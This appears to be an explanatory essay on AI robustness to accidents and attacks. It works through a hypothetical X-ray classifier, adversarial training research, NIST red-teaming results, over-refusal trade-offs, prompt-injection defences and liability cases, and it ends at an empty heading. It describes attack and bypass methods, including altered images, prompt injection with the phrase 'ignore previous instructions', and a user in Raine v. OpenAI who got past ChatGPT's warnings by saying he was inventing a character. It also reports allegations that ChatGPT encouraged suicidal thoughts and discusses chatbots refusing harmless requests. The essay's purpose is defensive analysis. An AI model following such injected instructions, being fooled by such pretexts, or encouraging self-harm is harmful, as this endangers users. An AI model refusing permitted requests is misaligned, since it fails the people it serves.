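If a safeguard works 90% of the time, an attacker who can try five times has a 41% chance of getting past it at least once.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

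The same reasoning applies to much rarer failures. Suppose the vendor tests the X-ray system on 3,000 independent ordinary images and finds no dangerous mistakes. If the true rate of dangerous mistakes is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the vendor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

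A failure rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for images that arrive by chance. But the dishonest clinic can keep submitting images until one produces the report it wants. If each try independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.999ᵏ.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

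The vendor's clean result is therefore compatible with a 63% chance that a clinic able to try 1,000 times would succeed at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the vendor would need about 58,000 clean trials.

Those figures assume that the clinic learns nothing from its earlier tries, but an adaptive attacker can do better. If the clinic used its first 900 tries to work out which images had a 1% chance, and spent the last 100 on those, its chance would rise from 63% to about 85%. Even 58,000 clean trials on ordinary images would provide no evidence about altered pixels, because none of those images had any. Defences that passed a fixed set of tests have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

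Trials can also be less independent than they look. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 26 airline tasks five times, for 130 runs. If an agent never failed and the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 2.3%. But an agent that succeeds at a task once may nearly always succeed at it again. In that case the evidence is closer to 26 trials, and the limit rises to 11%. A vendor who tested ten X-rays from each of 300 patients would have a similar problem.

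A lack of independence between attempts can hinder attackers too. If a system always gives the same answer to the same image, a clinic that submits one image 1,000 times has no better chance of success than if it had submitted it once.

### Three tests of the same product

NIST has tried both kinds of testing on the same products in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application had to do at least one of three jobs: discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals or plan trips.

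NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) called for model testing to confirm what an application could do, red teaming to put it under stress, and field testing to show how people used it normally. For model testing, NIST (2025) wrote a fixed list of questions, such as how to make hamburgers for someone with a nut allergy. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by revealing how a series ended. The spoilers stood in for more important information, such as personal data.

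Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how the NIST team turned the results into scores. They drew on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and expert ratings of 196 sessions. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk, and an application's overall score is the worst of its three results. They published scores for three applications:

| Application | Fixed questions | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
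|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application did worst on a different test. Judged only by its answers to the fixed questions, the trip planner would have seemed almost faultless. The meal planner had the opposite pattern, doing worst on the fixed questions and best with ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the meal planner may have struggled with scripted questions, that users may have missed faults the experts noticed, or that the fixed questions may have been unlike what people really ask about meals.

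The pilot illustrates how one test can miss what another finds, but its samples were too small to show how often this happens. NIST also warns against comparing the applications with one another because they did different jobs. NIST has continued the work by opening a draft evaluation framework called TEVV-Athlon for comment in August 2026 (NIST, 2026) and publishing a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations in September.

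### What each test has to specify

A report that the X-ray system "passed" is of little use without details of the test, and the details needed are different for ordinary failures and for attacks.

| What the vendor should state | Ordinary failures | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Which scanners, exposure settings and patients the test covered | What the attackers wanted, what they knew and what they could change |
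| Amount of testing | How many independent images, and how the testers chose them | How many tries the attackers had, how much time and money, and what they saw after each try |
| Result | The failure rate for each condition, with an upper limit | How many attackers succeeded, and how much effort they needed |
| When to test again | After a change of scanner or patients | After a new kind of attack or a change to the defences |

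NIST's questionnaire for red teamers covers how many attacks they tried, how many worked, how much effort was required and whether they had to change their strategy. However, the pilot's scores used only two of the answers, the number of successful attacks and a rating of how relevant the application's replies were. An application that red teamers attacked successfully after two minutes could therefore get the same score as one that took them an hour.

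The testing clause of the draft European cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, from CEN and CENELEC, has separate parts for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and red teaming. The part on adversarial inputs has headings for choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and making assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. No heading mentions the attacker's effort or number of tries, though the provisions on test design or acceptance criteria could cover them. If the final standard leaves them out, two vendors could both report a pass even if one gave its testers an afternoon and the other gave them a month.

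Article 9 of the EU AI Act has more general testing rules. Vendors must test a high-risk system before sale to make sure it performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15 on errors and attackers. They must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the purpose.

This wording works well for ordinary failures. Before testing, the X-ray vendor could set a limit of 0.1% for dangerous mistakes on each make of scanner. For attacks, the threshold must also specify the number of tries. The vendor might require that no more than 5% of attackers with a copy of the model and 1,000 tries succeed. If it applied only the 0.1% limit to each try, it could approve a system that an attacker has a 63% chance of beating within 1,000 tries.

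Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act's requirements apply to whole AI systems, but machine-learning researchers mostly test models on their own. Good results for the X-ray model would not show that the hospital's software delivers the model's warnings to the right radiologist. They add that Article 15 doesn't explain what part accuracy should play in measuring robustness. In the example from Taori and colleagues, the choice between the two models depends on whether the vendor measures accuracy on the new images or the points of accuracy lost.

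Some researchers would treat attacks and accidents together. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) proposes assurance cases for language models. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has the properties its developer claims. The paper defines an adversarial attack as any input that may lead to output the developers did not intend. This includes accidents by harmless users, because motives are often unclear.

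A developer can conveniently test a system against one list of troublesome inputs. But the developer would still need to record how often ordinary users are likely to send each input and whether someone could send it repeatedly.

### What a single score hides

Buyers like a single "robustness score" because it makes products easy to compare. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, training on attacks raised the average score across different kinds of image damage but lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast change by 30 percentage points. A buyer who saw only the average would have chosen the attack-trained model without knowing about that drop.

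The ARIA scores show that an average can also obscure what a test measured. The trip planner's red-teaming score of 2.88 is the average of the experts' ratings and the testers' own answers, so it should not be read as a 29% success rate for attackers. The experts rated eight things, only one of which was whether the application broke its rules. They also marked it down for unnatural dialogue and unnecessary information, and both of those ratings were worse than the one for breaking rules.

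Taking the worst result, as NIST does for the overall score, prevents a good result from cancelling a bad one, but it also hides improvements in the other results. If the meal planner's developer corrected every weakness the red teamers found, the planner's overall score would still be 6.30, because that figure comes from the fixed questions.

In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, objects to reducing complex AI systems to a single number. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes the intended result as a tree and "not a single real-valued score". The overall figure is at the top, and a reader can follow the branches down to the results for each test and then to individual ratings, but this helps buyers only if they receive the whole tree.

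Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. They worry that an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their separate safety score is

1 − (share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule) × (average severity when it does)

with severity set at 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a serious one. Even this score can hide a large difference. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 2.5% of tasks. An airline might accept the first agent if its mistakes were small errors in refunds, and refuse the second if it gave strangers access to passengers' bookings, but it would need to see both parts of the calculation to tell them apart.

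## Whether the same safeguards work against both

A vendor that has tested its X-ray system for both ordinary failures and attacks still has to decide how to protect it. One common safeguard is redundancy, a backup that takes over or raises an alarm when something fails. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act offers redundancy as one way to make a high-risk system robust, but doesn't require it.

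### Two models with the same weakness

Suppose the hospital runs two models on every X-ray, and each misses 1% of collapsed lungs. If their mistakes are independent, 0.01% of collapsed lungs get past both models (1% of 1%). But if the second model misses half of the collapsed lungs that the first one misses, 0.5% get past both, which is fifty times as many. Two models that learned from the old scanner's images would probably both make more mistakes on images from the new one.

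An attacker can look for mistakes that the models share. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) suggests that an image that fools one model often fools another because models trained on separate samples of the same kind of data tend to pick up the same faint clues. An attacker can defeat both models with one image by altering those clues to favor the wrong answer.

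The protection also depends on how the hospital combines the two answers. If it acts whenever either model reports disease, it will miss fewer sick patients, but the dishonest clinic, which wants a false report of disease, only has to fool one model. If it acts only when both models report disease, the clinic has to fool both, but the hospital will miss a collapsed lung whenever either model misses it, which is about 2% of the time if their mistakes are independent.

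A backup that works differently from the main system is likely to share fewer of its weaknesses. Nolte and colleagues note that the 2019 ethics guidelines behind the Act suggest switching from a statistical model to fixed rules or a human. A radiologist who can't see the clinic's faint pixel changes will read the healthy chest correctly.

### Sorting the safeguards

Many other safeguards help mainly with one kind of failure:

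| Safeguard | How it works | Helps mainly with |
|---|---|---|
| Training on more scanners | The model learns to ignore differences between machines | Accidents |
| A warning for unfamiliar images | Software sends images unlike the training data to a radiologist | Accidents |
| Adversarial training | The model practises on images altered to fool it | Attacks |
| A limit on submissions | Each clinic gets fewer chances to find a mistake | Attacks |
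| Limited permissions | The software can't carry out the most harmful actions | Both |
| Logs and recovery copies | Staff can find out what happened and undo it | Both |

The warning would probably catch images from the new scanner but miss an X-ray that differs from a real one by one grey level per pixel, because that image still looks familiar. A limit on submissions would make attacks less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, a clinic with a 0.1% chance of success per try had a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries, but with ten tries it would have a 1% chance. The limit would do nothing about the missed enlarged hearts, and it could delay an honest clinic in a busy week.

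### What adversarial training costs

In adversarial training, software repeatedly searches for the small change to an image that most increases the model's loss, then adjusts the model to answer correctly despite the change. The developer tries to minimise the adversarial risk R_adv(θ) instead of the ordinary risk R(θ). Researchers disagree about whether this necessarily makes the model less accurate on unaltered images.

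Tsipras and colleagues measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. A model with ordinary training classified 92.20% of unaltered photographs correctly, but none when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 41.93% and lowered it on unaltered photographs to 79.57%. Training on an equal mix of altered and unaltered photographs gave 37.56% accuracy under attack and 84.72% on unaltered photographs.

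They argue that the cost may be unavoidable for some tasks, and prove it for an artificial one. The task has one dependable clue, which is right 95% of the time, and a large number of faint clues. A model that averages the faint clues is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every faint clue slightly can reverse their combined message, and the model's accuracy falls below 1%. A model that uses only the dependable clue scores 95% with or without the attacker. In general, if the dependable clue is right with probability p, a model with an ordinary error rate of δ can have an accuracy under attack of at most

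δ · p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.95, a model that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data would not raise that limit.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the error rate under attack into two parts:

error under attack = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can alter to make it fail. System A from the earlier comparison has a natural error of 2% and a boundary error of 70%, while system B has 5% and 25%. Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, penalises a model for giving different answers to an image and its altered copy, and the developer sets the weight of the penalty. Models trained with TRADES reached about 57% accuracy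 under attack in a setting where earlier defences had reached no more than about 47%.

Hongyang Zhang, the lead author, also co-wrote a paper with a more hopeful conclusion, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020). The paper found that, on a scale from 0 to 1, any two CIFAR-10 training photographs from different categories differed by at least 0.21 in some colour value. Attackers in such experiments are typically allowed to change each value by only 0.031, so they can't turn one of these photographs into another from a different category. Yang and colleagues proved that when categories are this well separated, a model can be both perfectly accurate and resistant to such changes.

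None of the training methods they tested produced that model. Ordinary training reached 93.81% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 83.51% for adversarial training and 84.46% for one version of TRADES. The gap was smaller on photographs of house numbers when they added dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout, one version of TRADES reached 94.10% on unaltered images, and ordinary training reached 96.66%.

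In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the loss of accuracy from adversarial training to limited data. When a model has few examples, training it on altered copies of them can make it less accurate on other inputs. On CIFAR-10, the loss shrank as the training set grew. They also studied robust self-training, in which the model learns to stay close to an ordinary model's answers on extra unlabelled photographs. They proved that this removes the loss in a simplified linear problem. On CIFAR-10, it was more accurate than plain adversarial training on both altered and unaltered images, but this doesn't show that it matches an ordinary model on unaltered ones.

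Researchers disagree mainly about whether a model that is both accurate and resistant exists for a given task. Tsipras and colleagues designed an artificial task for which no such model exists. Raghunathan and colleagues reply that people are both accurate and resistant, since changes people can't see don't fool them. But Tsipras and colleagues observe that models outscore people on some image tests, possibly by using fragile clues that people ignore. X-rays may also be harder than CIFAR-10, because an X-ray showing early disease can look a lot like a healthy one. For now, a vendor should expect to lose some accuracy and measure how much.

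Later work has found similar drawbacks in methods meant to help models cope with changed conditions. A model might learn, for example, that images from portable machines usually show sicker patients, which improves its predictions at one hospital but worsens them at another. According to *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), methods that discourage such shortcuts often reduce accuracy under familiar conditions. The paper proposes training models to rely on causes, which should remain informative when conditions change.

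Protection against attacks can also conflict with protection against accidents. Qi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moayeri and colleagues that found a trade-off between resistance to attacks and resistance to natural changes in the data. Likewise, in the experiment by Ford and colleagues, training on attacks made a model much worse at handling changes in contrast. The AI Act doesn't specify how to balance the two, but Nolte and colleagues note that vendors must record their decisions about such trade-offs in the technical documentation.

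### Refusing too much

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train a model to refuse harmful requests. A stricter model may stop more misuse, but it may also refuse a nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, or a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process.

Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so a small increase in mistaken refusals can affect many people. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At its normal setting, it refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. At a stricter setting, it refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. The stricter setting therefore refuses 90 more harmful requests and about 25,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 280 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That might be worthwhile if the harmful requests concern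 biological weapons, but probably not if they are for rude jokes.

People also respond differently to a refusal. Someone who wants forbidden help can reword the request and try again, while the nurse may give up. Refusals can still be an easy way to prevent accidental harm, as Qi and colleagues argue, but developers need to test them on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as well as on harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues describe a toy classifier that gives the same answer to every input, so no attacker can change its answer, but it is wrong half the time. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every request would resist every jailbreak, but it would also refuse every harmless request.

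### Limiting what an agent can do

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop SQL injection by making the database treat whatever the person types as data. But a language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one stream of text, with no division between them, and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and advises them to make it less likely and limit the harm.

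Developers can make an attack harder by marking which parts of the text come from outside sources. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase them endlessly. David C puts more weight on ordinary software rules that restrict what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

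One rule, which David C takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's material should have no more privileges than that person. A patient who writes to the hospital can't delete medical records, so an agent reading the patient's letter shouldn't be able to either. A hidden instruction in the letter could still distort the agent's summary, but it couldn't make the agent delete records.

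Limits on permissions help with accidents for the same reason. In the reconstructions by Wang and colleagues, which involved no attacker, a separate test database was enough to stop coding agents from wiping the live one. But the rule about matching privileges is less useful against accidents. An agent working from a doctor's own notes would keep the doctor's permissions and could still delete the wrong record. The hospital would need to stop the agent from deleting records at all, or require a person to approve each deletion.

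Human approval works against both problems only if the person can see what is about to happen. If the agent writes the description on the approval screen, a hidden instruction could make it describe a deletion as a routine update. The screen should take the action and the name of the record directly from the software that will carry it out. Staff who approve hundreds of trivial actions a day may also stop reading the descriptions, so the hospital should save approval for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse.

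David C also recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool it uses. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal one early. The same failures could also mean that a software update has broken a tool, and staff can start investigating without knowing which is the cause.

Recovery needs more care when there may be an attacker. A nightly copy of the records is enough to undo most accidental deletions, but an intruder might delete the copy as well. The hospital should therefore keep at least one copy that neither the agent nor its usual administrators can change. David C's post is expert advice and doesn't measure how much each of these steps helps, but limits on permissions at least don't depend on recognising an attack.

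### When to publish a fault

Warning people about a fault is a safeguard against accidents. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. But a detailed warning can also help an attacker exploit the fault.

Publishing the rare exposure settings that force a healthy report could help attackers more than it prevents accidents. In a hospital that runs a million X-rays a year, it might prevent about one accidental failure a year, but it could also let someone who wants false healthy reports produce a thousand of them. The vendor could instead tell hospitals that certain settings make the system unreliable, send them an update that detects those settings, and publish the details once most hospitals have installed it.

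Delaying a warning is risky, because an attacker may already know about the flaw while hospitals that could protect themselves do not. Delay also makes sense only if a fix is coming. If prompt injection has no complete fix, waiting for one could mean never warning anyone. David C's public advice gives developers a chance to limit the harm now.

Although the new scanner's fault is accidental, a person who wanted to hide an enlarged heart from a life insurer could use the warning about it to choose a hospital that has the scanner. The vendor should still publish the warning, because many patients would benefit and the cheat would gain only a better chance of a wrong report. For any fault, the vendor can weigh how many accidents a warning would prevent against how many attacks it would make possible, taking into account how soon a repair will be ready.

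### Choosing with a fixed budget

Suppose the hospital also reads X-rays for outside clinics. Last year its system produced 100 false reports of disease, 40 because of the new scanner and 60 because a dishonest clinic altered images. Each led to the same unnecessary treatment, so they were equally harmful. The hospital can afford one of three safeguards:

- Retraining the model on the new scanner's images would prevent 30 of the 40 accidental false reports.
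- A filter built from last year's altered images would have caught 54 of those 60 images.
- A radiologist could check a random half of all reports of disease and spot 80% of the false ones, which would prevent 40% of the false reports from either cause.

A manager who combines accidents and attacks into one risk score might count how many of last year's 100 false reports would remain with each safeguard. The filter leaves 46, the radiologist 60 and retraining 70, so the manager buys the filter.

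But the clinic is an adaptive attacker. Suppose it sends 60 altered images again, spread evenly over the year, and finds a way around the filter after two months. The filter catches nine of the first ten images and only five of the remaining 50. The hospital ends the year with 86 false reports, more than with either of the other safeguards.

| Safeguard | False reports predicted from last year | False reports if the clinic adapts | False reports if the attacks stop |
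|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Filter | 46 | 86 | 40 |
| Radiologist | 60 | 60 | 24 |

The radiologist's checks keep working because the clinic can't tell which reports will be checked, and because changes too faint to see don't mislead a person. Retraining keeps working because the scanner doesn't change in response to it.

The manager could have made a better decision by forecasting the clinic's response before adding the numbers, but that requires estimating attacks separately from accidents. If the hospital expects n altered images next year, retraining leaves 10 + n false reports and the radiologist leaves 24 + 0.6n. These are equal when n is 35, so the hospital should retrain the model if it expects fewer than 35 and pay for the radiologist if it expects more.

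## Whether liability depends on an attacker's involvement

No safeguard will prevent every wrong report, and a patient hurt by one may want compensation. A court then has to decide who is liable, meaning who has to pay.

Suppose two patients sue the vendor of the X-ray system. The first went untreated because the system missed an enlarged heart on an image from the new scanner. The second had healthy lungs, but a dishonest clinic altered the image and the system reported a collapsed lung. A doctor put a drain into the patient's chest, and the wound became infected. The clinic is clearly liable to the second patient, but it may have closed or run out of money.

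### Four legal ideas

In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the vendor owed a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so and that the failure caused the injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless to skip a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. P × L is therefore the expected loss.

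Suppose the vendor could spend $200,000 to fix the fault that makes rare exposure settings produce a false healthy report, and each false report does $50,000 of harm. If chance alone would trigger the fault twice over the product's life, the expected loss is $100,000 and the vendor could reasonably leave the fault in place. If the vendor should also expect attackers to exploit it ten more times, the expected loss rises to $600,000 and leaving it is careless. An attacker's involvement can therefore strengthen the case against the vendor, as long as the vendor should have foreseen the attack. Juries rarely do this calculation, and the number of attacks would be the hardest figure to agree on.

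A product defect claim concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. In the United States, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing mistake, a bad design or an inadequate warning. To judge a design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, which makes the test similar to negligence. California also allows a claim that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

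Foreseeability means that a reasonable vendor would have anticipated this general kind of harm, even without predicting which clinic would cheat. An intervening act is something another person does between the defendant's mistake and the injury. If a court decides that the act broke the chain of causation, the defendant is no longer liable.

The two patients' cases would raise different questions under each idea:

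| Legal idea | Missed enlarged heart | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Did the vendor test enough scanners, or warn about those it had not tested? | Did the vendor take reasonable steps against tampering? |
| Product defect | Would training on more scanners have prevented the mistake? | Would a less sensitive model or a check on the file have prevented it? |
| Foreseeability | Easy to show, because hospitals replace scanners | Arguable, because researchers had demonstrated such attacks |
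| Intervening act | Buying a scanner is unlikely to break the chain | The clinic's fraud might break it |

### Whether a deliberate bypass lets the developer off

Qi and colleagues suggest that an attacker's involvement could help a developer avoid liability. In the United States, a company that has no safety guardrails could be liable if its model fails and someone is hurt. If a company follows best practice but users deliberately get around its guardrails and use the model to do harm, a court might find that the users broke the causal link between the company and the harm, even though the bypass was a security failure.

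*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death. Henderson and his co-authors find many obstacles to holding anyone liable for what a model writes, but argue that AI should not have blanket immunity.

The second company faced an attack but had also taken more care than the first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the attack's effect on liability. If the second company's model had failed by accident despite the same guardrails, a negligence claim might have been just as weak. A company that left out an easy protection would also have a poor excuse if an attacker exploited the gap. Much of the difference may therefore come from the care each company took.

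American law also has a rule for crimes that a defendant should have expected. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, if the likelihood of someone's act is what made the defendant's conduct careless, that act doesn't prevent liability, even if it is a crime. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder assaulted and robbed a tenant in the hallway of her apartment building in Washington. The landlord had let security decline while crime in the building was rising.

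However, an injured person can lose even if the attack was foreseeable. *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) concerned a woman who died after taking a Tylenol painkiller capsule that someone had laced with cyanide. Similar poisonings in 1982 had made tampering foreseeable. But the manufacturer had since sealed the package in three ways, and a federal court in New York rejected the claim that the packaging was defective.

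The vendor of the X-ray system would find it hard to call the clinic's attack unforeseeable, since Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated attacks on chest X-ray classifiers in 2018 and predicted that clinics might profit from them. The patient would find it harder to show what the vendor should have done. Adversarial training might have defeated the altered image, but the vendor could reply that it would have caused more misdiagnoses among other patients. Checking for a valid signature from the scanner would not have made diagnoses less accurate, so the patient has a stronger case if the vendor could have added that check cheaply.

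Qi and colleagues note that a developer can argue that there is no settled practice for stopping attacks on language models. They quote the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who wrote in 2020 that it was unclear what reasonable care would mean for the security of AI in operation. This uncertainty makes it harder for claimants to win, but it should shrink as standards bodies publish more guidance. Following industry practice also doesn't always protect a defendant. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Hand held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

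Even if the attack doesn't break the chain of causation, it may reduce what the patient receives. Many US states let a jury divide responsibility by percentage. Suppose the damages are $100,000, and the jury assigns 80% to the clinic and 20% to the vendor. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient gets $20,000 if the clinic has no money. States differ on whether to limit defendants to their own shares, and on whether a jury may divide responsibility between a careless defendant and a deliberate wrongdoer.

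### The misuse defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent. According to their complaint, the chatbot encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his parents, and OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing.

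*ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reported that OpenAI said the chatbot had not caused Adam's death and blamed his misuse of it. The company said ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had avoided its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was inventing a character. Futurism quotes the court filing, which attributes the harm to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

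These labels have different legal effects. "Unauthorized" refers to OpenAI's terms of service, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. But a company that prohibits a use has usually foreseen it, so the ban may undermine the argument that the use was unforeseeable. That argument would be weaker still if the monitoring system flagged the messages. In California, misuse completely defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Lesser misuse may reduce the damages.

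Adam's case also shows why labeling a user an "attacker" can be a poor guide to liability. Inventing a character to get past a safeguard is technically a jailbreak, but a warning about suicide exists largely to protect users like him, including those who try to avoid it. The Raines can argue that a safeguard so easy to bypass was itself the defect. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT gave ample warnings and that something else caused his death.

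American courts have also not settled whether this kind of software counts as a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, so strict product liability would not apply. It predicts that negligence claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) cites an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida accepted that a chatbot app may be a product.

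On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that the courts handle the Raine case together with similar suits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12. In August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. None of these steps decides whether ChatGPT was defective or whether misuse excuses OpenAI.

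OpenAI argues differently when a user hurts someone else. In a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This defence is again about foreseeability, and it doesn't depend on whether the gunman had to bypass a safeguard. But OpenAI can't blame the claimant for misusing ChatGPT if someone else was using it.

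### The European rule on outsiders

In the EU, the second patient would have a better chance of recovering the full amount. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive expressly includes software, so a European court applying it won't have to decide whether an AI system is a product, which is disputed in the US.

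A patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and any "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". Poor protection against attack can therefore make a product defective, just as poor performance on a new scanner can. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies to medical devices, it should help courts decide how well a device should resist attack.

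Under Article 13 of the directive, an outsider's act does not reduce the maker's liability for an injury that the act and a defect caused together. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. In the case with damages of 100,000, the vendor would owe the patient the whole sum and could then try to recover some of it from the clinic, so the patient would no longer bear the risk that the clinic has disappeared.

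The 1985 directive already had a similar rule about outsiders. The new directive's larger change is to name software and cybersecurity, which makes it easier to argue that a vulnerability to attack is a defect.

That argument will probably decide most cases, because a patient can rely on Article 13 only after proving a defect. The vendor could say that nobody is entitled to expect an X-ray system to withstand every possible change of one grey level, since no known training method achieves this without some loss of accuracy. The patient could reply that the vendor should have checked where the file came from.

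The directive gives a maker a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit it. This defence would not help the X-ray vendor much, because researchers have known about adversarial examples for over a decade. It depends on whether anyone could have found the problem, and finding the problem is easier than fixing it. In an American negligence case, by contrast, the lack of a good fix could be the vendor's best argument.

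The maker also remains liable for defects caused by failing to supply safety updates while the software is within its control. If the vendor learns about the exposure settings a year after the sale and does nothing, it can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody knew about them at the time of sale.

The first patient has some advantages too. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult for the patient to prove, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. And according to the directive's recitals, the vendor can't make an otherwise defective product safe by warning that it had tested only two makes of scanner.

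The directive does allow a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. In a case like Raine's, a European court could therefore consider what the user did, but it would have to ignore an outsider's contribution.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain harms, such as death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. The insurer that paid the dishonest clinic has only lost money, so it would have to claim on another basis, such as its contract with the vendor.

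### The law Europe withdrew

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. It dealt with claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving such claims to each country's own law.

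The incidents of July 2026 led to calls for new rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir (2026) that several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the law. The members, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, were concerned that people and businesses lack full protection when large AI companies run harmful experiments.

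The Product Liability Directive would be little use to a business in Hugging Face's position. A company can't claim under it, and a developer still testing a model may not have placed it on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents. The Act lets regulators demand information and impose fines, but a fine doesn't compensate the company whose systems the agent entered.

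### Google's own words

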